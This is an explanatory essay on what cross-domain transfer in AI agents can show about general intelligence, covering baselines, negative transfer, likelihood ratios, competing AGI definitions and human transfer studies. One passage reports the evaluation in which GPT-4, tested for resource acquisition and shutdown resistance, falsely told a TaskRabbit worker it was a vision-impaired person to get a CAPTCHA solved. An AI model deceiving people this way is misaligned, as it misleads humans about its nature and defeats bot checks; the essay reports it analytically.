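# What cross-domain transfer should count as evidence of general intelligence

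## Transfer, agents and the inference to general intelligence

Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance at another. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have studied it for decades, mostly because examples of the task at hand are often scarce while examples of a related task are plentiful. More recently, people have also used transfer as evidence. When a system improves at one kind of work and then does better at a different kind, they often conclude that it has become more general, and some see a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the breadth of a human mind. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on what else could have produced the gain.

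### Models, scaffolds and agents

Most current AI systems start from a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the main stage, a language model learns to predict missing or following words across a huge body of text. Developers can then train it further on a narrower task, called fine-tuning, or keep its weights fixed ("frozen") and describe the task in a prompt.

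The word "foundation" also implies that the model is unfinished. As Bommasani and colleagues stress, it is only one component of a working system. In an AI agent, most of the rest is the scaffold (some papers say "harness"), which consists of the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model. A simple scaffold for programming might show the model a bug report, then let it open files and run tests, returning the results each time, until it submits a fix. The same frozen model may solve more or fewer tasks with a different scaffold.

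There is no agreed definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI emphasises that the system completes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions fit a model with a scaffold that lets it act over several steps towards a goal, and that description is precise enough for questions about transfer.

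Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and an agent solves one when its fix passes the project's tests. A benchmark score overstates an agent's ability if the developers also used those tasks to build it. If they try fifty versions of an agent on the same sixty tasks and keep the top scorer, part of the winner's lead is luck, and the lead will shrink on fresh tasks. To avoid this, developers can use a held-out test, a set of tasks that they keep out of both training and selection and use only for the final score.

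### Transfer as a difference

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, put the core idea of transfer simply: experience with one task can help a system learn a related but different one. The task that supplies the experience is the source task, and the other is the target task. Transfer is then a difference between two scores:

transfer = score on the target after learning the source − score on the target without learning the source

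Subtracting the baseline matters because a high score on the target may owe almost nothing to the source. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes a method for agents to search for better versions of their own code. Two agents that the method found while running on GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.3% and 85.0% of the tested SWE-bench Verified tasks when run on a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agent from before the search solved 81.7% on that second model, so the improvement that carried over was 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points.

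(The experiment changes the model under the agent's code. It is a test of whether the code still helps when a different model runs it, which papers on agents call cross-model transfer, and it leaves open whether the improvement would reach a different kind of task. Only transfer between tasks bears directly on generality.)

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) argue in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* that a test of transfer must compare the same learning algorithm with and without the source data. If one instead compares an algorithm that had the source data with the best available algorithm that did not, the difference may come from the algorithms. The same problem arises with agents. If a team improves its agent on programming, moves it to a newer model and then finds a higher score on legal questions, the newer model may explain the gain. The fair baseline is the agent from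 before the programming improvements, run on the newer model.

The difference can also be negative. When learning the source makes the target score worse, the effect is called negative transfer. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a long-standing problem in the field. Wang and colleagues define it through a "negative transfer gap", which is the algorithm's expected error with source and target data minus its expected error with target data alone, so a positive gap means harm. They trace the harm to divergence between source and target. In their extreme case, the inputs look the same in both domains but the source labels are pure noise, so an algorithm that relies on those labels will almost surely do worse. Milder cases arise when two domains share some structure and the algorithm fails to discard the part they do not share.

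*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that draw on a shared pool of memories from different kinds of programming task. These memories include code snippets, records of past debugging and general principles. The pool raised the average score over six coding benchmarks by 3.7%, but the study also found cases of negative transfer. An average gain can hide losses on individual benchmarks. This matters for claims about generality, because a system that gains a lot on two benchmarks and does slightly worse on four others has arguably become more specialised.

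The size of any transfer also depends on how well the system already performed. Wang and colleagues note that an algorithm with no labelled examples of the target starts from a weak baseline, so almost any source data will help it, whereas one with plenty of target examples has little to gain and may perform worse. Foundation models complicate this because pretraining is itself a form of transfer learning. GPT-3 could already perform passably on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. Any experiment on an agent that contains such a model therefore measures additional transfer, usually smaller than the very large transfer from pretraining.

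### Recent claims

The self-improving coding agent is one of two developments that have made the question pressing in 2026. Such an agent edits its own code, tests the result and keeps the versions that work better. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes one that changes its scaffold but not the model's weights. After the agent evolved on a set of programming exercises called Polyglot-60, its scaffold scored higher than before on two other software benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, with no further self-improvement. The paper takes this as a sign that the agent probably found reusable ways of working. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports gains that remain when the model is changed, and attributes them mainly to changes in the agent's workflow and use of tools. *Hyperagents* (2026), which builds on an earlier self-rewriting agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine,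 claims that skill at self-improvement can itself transfer to new domains.

AI companies also now publish figures on how much of their own research AI performs, because of concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that share as a public measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company found that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46% success rate in October, up from 23% in March, on research tasks that take a human two to four hours.

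These figures are important for forecasting, but they track how much work the systems do and include no baseline that would isolate the effect of learning one task on another, so they don't measure transfer. They do suggest that progress is uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs and in 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. Outsiders can check only some of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

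### The inference

To get from a transfer result to a claim about general intelligence takes an argument, which people rarely spell out. It can be set out as follows:

1. A system improved on domain A.
2. It therefore does better on domain B.
3. A general capacity explains this better than any rival explanation does.
4. So the result is evidence of general intelligence.

Premises 1 and 2 are matters of measurement, and a good baseline and a held-out test go a long way towards settling them. Premise 3 is harder. A general capacity, in the sense the argument needs, is an ability that does not depend on the particular content of A or B, such as planning, noticing one's own mistakes or learning quickly from a few examples. At least four other things can produce the same gain:

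- **Shared content or format.** B may call for much the same knowledge as A, or set its tasks in the same form, so that practice on A is partly practice on B.
- **Earlier exposure.** The system may have met B, or something very close to it, before the experiment began, most likely in its pretraining data.
- **The developers' own work.** People may have built knowledge of B into the scaffold, the tools or the choice of training tasks.
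- **Ability the model already had.** The model may have been able to do B all along, and the work on A merely brought this out.

Several of these can operate at once, and the same data often fit more than one. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) is a good example, partly because it is unusually explicit about the problem. It notes that a training run is usually judged successful if the model scores higher on a benchmark in the same format as the training data, which doesn't show what the model learned. The researchers trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built programming tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They then tested it on six outside benchmarks, including one whose tasks run for hours, far longer than anything in the training. The trained model solved tasks that the base model had failed, and on one benchmark,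 DeepSWE, its median number of steps fell from 150 to 98.

The paper concludes that the base model largely had the domain knowledge already, and that the training instilled "a way of finishing work". The base model's typical failures were losing track of requirements, testing too narrowly, breaking things that had worked, and checking its results against weak evidence. Habits that prevent such failures would be useful well beyond programming, and to that extent premise 3 looks plausible. But because the base model could already do what these habits require and often didn't, the training can also be described as making existing ability more reliable, and higher scores alone cannot show which description is right.

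Premise 3 also does not by itself establish the conclusion, because a capacity could be general across all of programming without extending beyond it. How much such a capacity would count towards general intelligence depends on how one defines AGI.

### How much a result is worth

"Evidence" has so far gone without a definition, and the argument needs one, since a result can be consistent with a hypothesis and still do almost nothing to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives the standard probabilistic account. Evidence supports one hypothesis over an incompatible one if it was more probable on the first than on the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. For transfer the ratio is:

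probability of the transfer if the system has a general capacity ÷ probability of the transfer if it has none

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent improves at repairing Python programs and then does better at repairing Java programs. The chance of this might be 0.8 if the agent had gained a general capacity, and 0.6 if it had not, because the two tasks have so much in common. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, so the result is very weak evidence of a general capacity. Now suppose that the researchers choose a target with different content and a different format, write its tasks after the model's training ended, and find that the original agent cannot solve them even with many attempts. These controls might cut the chance of improvement without a general capacity to 0.1. If the agent still improves, and the other chance is still 0.8, the ratio is 8.

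By Bayes' theorem, a person's odds after seeing the evidence should be their earlier odds multiplied by the ratio, so their conclusion depends on their starting opinion. Someone who gave the general capacity a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) should move to 25% after the Java result, and to about 67% after the controlled one.

The same arithmetic covers failure:

| Test (invented figures) | Chance of transfer with a general capacity | Chance of transfer without one | Ratio if transfer appears | Ratio if it does not |
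|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python to Java, no controls | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| New content, format and tasks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.22 |

Failing the uncontrolled test would halve the odds that the system has a general capacity, while passing it would raise them by only a third. An easy test is therefore informative mainly when the system fails it.

The table holds the first probability fixed at 0.8, but controls can lower it too, because a system with a general capacity may still fail on a target very remote from the source. If the controls lowered the first probability to 0.3 while cutting the second to 0.1, a success would have a ratio of only 3. Making a test harder strengthens the evidence from a success only if it lowers the probability of success under the rival explanations by a larger factor than under general capacity.

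The classical school of statistics, which goes back to R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, rejects this account of evidence. Even likelihoodists, who build their whole method on such ratios, would object to this application, because they allow a ratio only where each hypothesis assigns the data a precise probability. "The system has a general capacity" does not, because it covers a family of more specific claims, some of which make transfer to Java nearly certain and others only somewhat likely. The objection to the numbers is fair, and nobody should report a ratio of 8 for a real experiment on this basis. But the comparison can be made without them. If a control makes the gain less likely under the rival explanations and leaves its probability under a general capacity roughly unchanged, a success is stronger evidence. Judging even that requires saying which tasks a general capacity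 ought to help with.

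## What definitions of general intelligence ask a system to show

Definitions of general intelligence differ over which tasks a general capacity should help with, and whether one skill has to help with another at all. Most use one of three criteria: breadth, transfer or efficiency. Breadth is the range of tasks a system does well, transfer is how much learning one skill helps with another, and efficiency is how little data and built-in knowledge the system needs to learn a new skill. If practice at programming raises an agent's score on legal questions, that could be decisive evidence of general intelligence under the transfer criterion but almost irrelevant under the breadth criterion.

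### Breadth of skill

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into a single idea: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then made the idea exact:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far.
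- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is one example and a coin-guessing game is another.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
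- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose weights that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

A toy example with two agents and three environments shows how the formula works. Its complexities are invented, and real ones would be much larger.

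| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward of a chess specialist | Reward of a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing the same button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.163 |

The simple learner scores more than 160 times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, below an elementary program that only keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward.

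This score does not measure transfer between environments, because the agent enters each one with a blank history and can't use what it learned in another. Learning within an environment does affect the score. A slow learner misses reward, and an environment made up of several tasks in a row would favor an agent that carried something over from one task to the next. Yet Legg and Hutter motivate the formula with an example of transfer. They write that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

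The formula has well-known problems. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The weights are more troubling because, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but performance on those at or below 100 bits almost completely determines the score. In the toy example, complete mastery of chess would add 0.001 to the learner's total. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor outright.

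The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language alters K by at most a constant, which is small for any reasonable choice of language. But a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015) later concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is entirely subjective for this reason.

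More practical schemes consider tasks that people do instead of the space of all environments. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, separates performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Its levels run from 0 (no AI) through "Emerging", "Competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th) and "Virtuoso" (the 99th) to "Superhuman", where the system outperforms everyone. A system can reach a high level on only a narrow range of tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that under this scheme the Go program AlphaGo counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI, while the broad systems of around 2024 reached only Emerging AGI.

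Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how diverse those tasks are. Lassiter and Bent contrast this with Morris and colleagues' scheme, which ties the classification to a performance threshold. Suppose an agent's score on legal questions rises from 30% to 40% after practice at programming. If neither score counts as mastery, the agent's degree of generality stays the same, and it moves up a level in Morris and colleagues' scheme only if the extra ten points carry it past a percentile threshold. Both schemes would treat the gain the same way if the developers had trained the agent on legal questions directly.

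Placing a system at a percentile also requires human scores on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, says existing efforts lack robust comparisons with people.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrow their tasks from psychology. To count as AGI on their definition, an AI must have mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they adapt human tests to check for this. The tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test scores. It yields ten abilities, each worth ten points:

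| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Stronger models have since replaced both of these, so the totals are out of date, but the zeros for memory storage still show a problem with adding scores up. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets exceptional performance in one domain hide complete absence in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores instead of adding them, would give GPT-5 a total of zero. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions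 can count as generally intelligent. The answer is not clearly no, since people with severe amnesia can still do well on IQ tests. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

"A Definition of AGI" warns about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, developers feed a model very long inputs because it cannot store what it learned in earlier sessions. By the same reasoning, a scaffold that lets a coding agent look up its old notes would compensate for missing memory without giving the agent the ability to remember.

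The battery has no item that tests transfer. Eleven of its hundred points measure learning directly, with ten for storing new information and one for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. A gain that spreads from programming to law would appear only as higher scores for the abilities the two share.

### Transfer between skills

Two systems could get identical scores on the same ten tasks after different training. Developers might train one on each task separately, while the other learns three and can then do the remaining seven. The two would score the same on a measure of breadth, but many people would call the second more intelligent, and it would be more intelligent under some definitions.

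Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, wrote in 2014 that a generally intelligent system can achieve a variety of goals in a variety of contexts and handle problems "quite different from those anticipated by its creators" (quoted in Calderonio, 2025, *The Start Button Problem*). Calderonio also attributes to Goertzel the requirement that such a system should be able to carry knowledge from one task to another. By this definition, a system that could not transfer knowledge would not be generally intelligent, however many tasks it could do.

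Transfer is difficult to recognise. Calderonio's example comes from the Alignment Research Center's test of whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and resist being shut down. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it contacted a worker on TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. Calderonio infers that GPT-4 transferred knowledge across domains to come up with an acceptable excuse.

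GPT-4's TaskRabbit episode is weak evidence of transfer. The test had no baseline, so we can't tell which earlier learning made the difference. Plausible excuses are common in the text language models train on, so earlier exposure is a serious alternative explanation. Calderonio also reports that the human operators gave the model hints at several points, including that a TaskRabbit worker could solve the puzzle. The episode does show that GPT-4 could combine several things it knew to pursue a goal, which is a kind of breadth.

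### Efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all. Given unlimited data or built-in knowledge, developers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks and has almost no power to generalize. On Chollet's definition, the intelligence of a system is its efficiency at acquiring skill over some scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. In full, the measure is:

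I = average over tasks T of [ ω(T) × θ(T) × Σ p(C) × GD(T, C) ÷ (P(T) + E(T, C)) ], with the sum running over curricula C

- θ(T) is the level of skill that the system has to reach on the task, and ω(T) is a weight that makes skill on different tasks comparable.
- C is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability.
- GD(T, C) is generalization difficulty: the share of a solution to the test that does not follow from the simplest solution to the training examples.
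- P(T) stands for priors, the share of the solution that was in the system before training began.
- E(T, C) stands for experience, the relevant information that the training supplied, on the same scale.

Leaving out the weights and the sum, each task contributes:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems both reach 80% on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, with a generalization difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.2. The first has an experience of 0.2, and the second, which needed four times as much practice, has 0.8. The first gets 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.0 and the second gets 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4, so by this measure the first is two and a half times as intelligent. The gap would usually be even larger, because more examples usually leave less to work out, which would lower the second system's generalization difficulty too. If the training examples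 already contain everything the test requires, generalization difficulty is zero, and so is the measured intelligence, even for a perfect score.

Chollet's formula puts both priors and experience in the denominator, so the transfer of content does not by itself make an agent more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Say an agent learns programming and then does well on legal questions because some of what it learned applies to both. The shared knowledge counts as a prior if measurement starts after the agent learns programming, and as experience if it starts before. The agent would score higher if it got further on legal questions than its priors and practice would lead one to expect. The formula thus tries to isolate general capacity by discounting shared content and earlier exposure.

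Chollet distinguishes handling situations that are new to the system from handling situations that are also new to its developers, and calls the latter developer-aware generalization. A tax program may correctly fill in a form it has never processed because a programmer foresaw that form and wrote a rule for it. The form was new only to the program, so the success reflects the programmer's intelligence. Goertzel refers to the same ability when he writes of problems that a system's creators did not anticipate. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are an attempt to test for developer-aware generalization.

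The measure is hardly more practical than Legg and Hutter's. It too relies on Kolmogorov complexity, and nobody knows how to calculate what share of the solution to a new task a foundation model absorbed from trillions of words of text. It is mostly useful as a list of what an experiment should hold fixed. Some also doubt the idea behind it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

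*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) cites and builds on Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. For Wang, the shortage of knowledge, time and computing power is part of what makes a response intelligent, and an agent that could try every possibility would not need intelligence. Bennett considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete all the tasks the other can, plus some it can't. His account also covers how fast a system adapts and how much energy it uses. On this account, an AGI would adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, who has to plan experiments, learn about cause and effect, and decide when to stop exploring and act.

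Bennett's comparison needs no weights, but it often gives no answer, because neither system ranks higher if each can do something the other can't. Bennett also criticises Chollet and Legg and Hutter for treating intelligence as a property of software alone, when success depends jointly on the software, the hardware that runs it and the environment that decides what counts as success. This criticism seems right, and it applies especially to agents because of their scaffolds.

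### Two hard cases

The criteria give the most clearly different results for systems that meet only one of them. Suppose a company offers ten thousand separate programs through one chat window, each built for a single task, with a switchboard that sends every request to the right one. The product would do very well on breadth. It could score up to 89% on the battery from Hendrycks and colleagues, losing only the points for learning. It would have more trouble with *Levels of AGI*, because the "general" column of that scheme includes learning new skills, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2* (2024) explains. It fails the transfer criterion, since improving one program leaves the others unchanged. It scores close to zero on Chollet's criterion, because all of its skill came from developers and training data.

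In 2007, Legg and Hutter argued that IQ tests work for humans because we can safely assume that a person is not just a collection of algorithms for answering IQ questions. A computer might be just that, and could then earn a respectable IQ while being nearly useless outside the test. This possibility is the best reason to care about transfer. Testers can sample only a few tasks, and a score on those tasks predicts performance on the rest only if something connects them. Transfer is evidence of such a connection.

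But a real system need not be just a collection of specialists. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, note that some models send each query to specialised subsets of their parameters, and argue that these models owe their best performance to this internal specialisation. If the switchboard that routes queries could also combine experts to handle a request that none of them could manage alone, the system would have some generality, located in the switchboard.

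The opposite case is an agent that can do very little so far but can learn any new trade in a week from a handful of examples. It scores low on *Levels of AGI* and on the ten-ability battery until it learns more, but very high on Chollet's measure. The transfer criterion cannot be applied at first, because the agent has almost no skills to carry over. An evaluator would have to teach it something, then test whether that helped with anything else.

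Legg and Hutter also discuss this case, asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They think the disagreement is about time scale. Solving a hard problem at once may reflect experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of options, so they treat intelligence as the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. An agent that learns fast scores well on their formula because it collects most of the available reward. For the same reason, they prefer "dynamic" tests, in which the tester gives feedback after each problem and watches the test-taker adapt, to "static" tests of existing ability.

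Most people would probably hesitate to call either system generally intelligent, which suggests that the ordinary notion includes both having many skills and being able to acquire more. A transfer experiment alone doesn't fully test either of these, because it shows that one skill helped with another but not how many skills the system has or how much training each one took.

### The dispute over whether AGI exists

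In a 2026 *Nature* comment titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that it does. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, cite the comment as a symptom of confusion about the term. They reject the idea that language alone is enough for intelligence, and bring up Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of whether a machine could walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. People can do this because they adapt to places they have never seen.

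*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) offers a different reply. It applies the psychometric definition to a strong claim that AGI has arrived, which uses the well-educated adult as its standard. The systems tested in 2025 do not pass, because the definition requires parity across the whole profile of abilities and theirs was uneven. This reply holds only if parity in every ability is a justified requirement, and it concerns models that are no longer the best. It does show that a system can be human-level on average while falling short in some abilities.

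Goldfeder and colleagues want to abandon the goal of generality. They argue that humans are not general, because evolution equipped people only for a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people fail to notice this because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player in history, still plays far worse than a program that is not particularly difficult to write. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm works best on every problem, and argue that with limited resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat one that attempts all of them. Their model of success is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will match a specialist at either task.

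Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides have a point, but the theorem is weaker evidence than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. It concerns performance over all possible problems, most of which have no structure to learn. The problems people care about share structure, and a system that exploits it can be good at a great many of them. Goldfeder and colleagues also concede much of what they set out to deny when they propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans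 can do, and at useful tasks beyond those, and would be measured by how fast it learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition and object mainly to calling it general. Their argument counts against breadth as a goal but barely against efficiency in learning new skills.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, sorts definitions of AGI into four families and finds fault with all of them. Definitions by breadth of tasks face the problem of the ten thousand programs. Definitions by transfer require a system to be able to learn what a human can learn, but they don't settle whether prompting, fine-tuning or complete retraining counts as learning, so very broad pretraining can pass for transfer. Lists of abilities such as planning and memory are never complete. Theories that posit a single underlying mechanism tend to be impossible to compute or test.

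Kriuk proposes to ask who does the adapting. A system is narrow if humans have to change it whenever its circumstances change, and by that standard most foundation models are narrow, since people write the prompts and run the fine-tuning. The accompanying "adaptivity index" counts the settings that humans must choose for each new task:

index = (1 − settings the system needs ÷ settings a hand-tuned specialist needs) × performance relative to that specialist

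A system that needs 5 settings where the specialist needs 50, and performs 90% as well, scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Kriuk admits that the count is crude and that developers could game it by hiding their choices in the training. The index also measures something other than generality, since a self-improving coding agent that took over decisions about its scaffold from its developers would raise its index on programming tasks even if it got no better at anything else.

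A more radical view is that "general" has no meaning until the tasks are specified. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines generality as expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, under a stated budget of computing power, memory, data and time. "Human-level" does not specify such a distribution, because humans vary enormously and are adapted to a particular range of tasks. "Able to solve any problem" also fails, because some problems are provably unsolvable by any algorithm. If the definition covers only solvable problems, its meaning depends entirely on that restriction.

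Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as an AGI. For example, with a pass mark of 90%, an agent that solves every programming task and no spatial ones passes if 10% of the tasks are spatial and fails if 11% are. As long as scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the tasks changes the average by at most one percentage point, so the yes-or-no label is much more fragile than the average score. That is a good reason to report scores by type of task and to distrust announcements that a system has or has not become an AGI. Majumdar further proves that no computable procedure, including one an agent runs on itself, can certify every agent correctly, though people can still gather statistical evidence about a particular agent.

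Majumdar's framework includes a separate condition for transfer, which uses the same agent starting from scratch as the baseline. With finite resources, the benefit of transfer has a limit that depends on how much structure the old and new tasks share. A transfer result is therefore hard to interpret without some account of how much the tasks have in common.

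## How different two tasks must be for transfer to count

Psychologists have argued about how much two tasks must share for learning to transfer between them since the start of the twentieth century, when schools commonly assumed that exercises in careful attention would improve a pupil's attention in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this assumption in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*.

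### Transfer in people

Five people practised marking every word in a book that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after the practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every A on a sheet of 500 capitals. As a baseline, eight other people took three of these tests twice with no practice in between. They were 5% to 14% faster the second time but missed more words.

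The practice helped much less with similar tasks than with the practised one. In a related experiment, one person spent about 250 minutes marking verbs and became 30% faster, with half as many errors. On other parts of speech, the same person took only about 4% less time and made 50 errors instead of 15. Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking any one person's record too seriously, but the general pattern held. The five people's accuracy improved most clearly on words with *s* and *p* and words with *e* and *r*, and both of these pairs share a letter with the practised pair.

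They concluded that practising one task improves another only where the two contain identical elements. An element could be a piece of knowledge, a habit or a way of moving the eyes across a page. In another experiment, people practised estimating rectangle areas and improved less on other shapes than on rectangles. Some of the improvement carried over because people who noticed that they tended to guess too low could correct for it with any shape.

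That example also exposes a weakness in the theory. A habit of correcting for one's own bias is useful in so many tasks that, as an "identical element", it is hard to tell apart from a general capacity. The theory is still useful because anyone who uses it to claim transfer has to name what the two tasks share.

Later psychologists called transfer "near" when the two tasks share a lot and "far" when they share little. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, give the example of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) or at Chinese (far). They admit that some cases are ambiguous. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed a century of inconclusive debate on the failure to say in which respects the tasks differ. They proposed nine:

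| | Dimension | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Learned skill | A specific procedure or a general principle |
| | Performance change | Speed, accuracy or the choice of approach |
| | Memory demands | Whether the learner must recall what to use or is told |
| Context | Knowledge domain | The subject matter |
| | Physical context | The place |
| | Temporal context | The delay between learning and test |
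| | Functional context | The purpose, such as schoolwork or play |
| | Social context | Working alone or with others |
| | Modality | The form, such as writing or speech |

Two tasks can be near on some of these dimensions and far on others, so Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Studies of transfer often did not define it at all, according to a review of educational research from 2003 to 2009 cited by Dinsmore et al. (2014).

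Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, estimated a single size anyway. Cognitive training means demanding exercises, such as memory drills, chess, music lessons or video games, that people do in the hope of improving their general mental ability. The researchers combined earlier meta-analyses, which are themselves statistical summaries of many experiments, and so covered 21,968 participants. They measured how much more the trained groups improved than the control groups, in standard deviations. (On an IQ test, 0.30 standard deviations would be four or five points.)

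| | All studies, uncorrected | Stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Near transfer: memory training to other memory tests | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer: all programmes to other abilities and school subjects | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The stricter comparison corrects for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to get published more often. It also includes only studies with an active control group, whose members do some other demanding activity. People who believe they are receiving useful training may try harder on the final test, and an active control group lets researchers subtract that effect. Gobet and Sala note that one laboratory with unusually large effects often had its controls fill in biographical questionnaires rather than do a demanding activity.

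Sala and colleagues also answer Barnett and Ceci. If the true size of far transfer differed by kind, the results should vary more than they would by chance alone, and in the stricter comparison they didn't. This is a strong reply for the programmes they studied, but it doesn't cover every way of teaching, and they measured effects only immediately after training.

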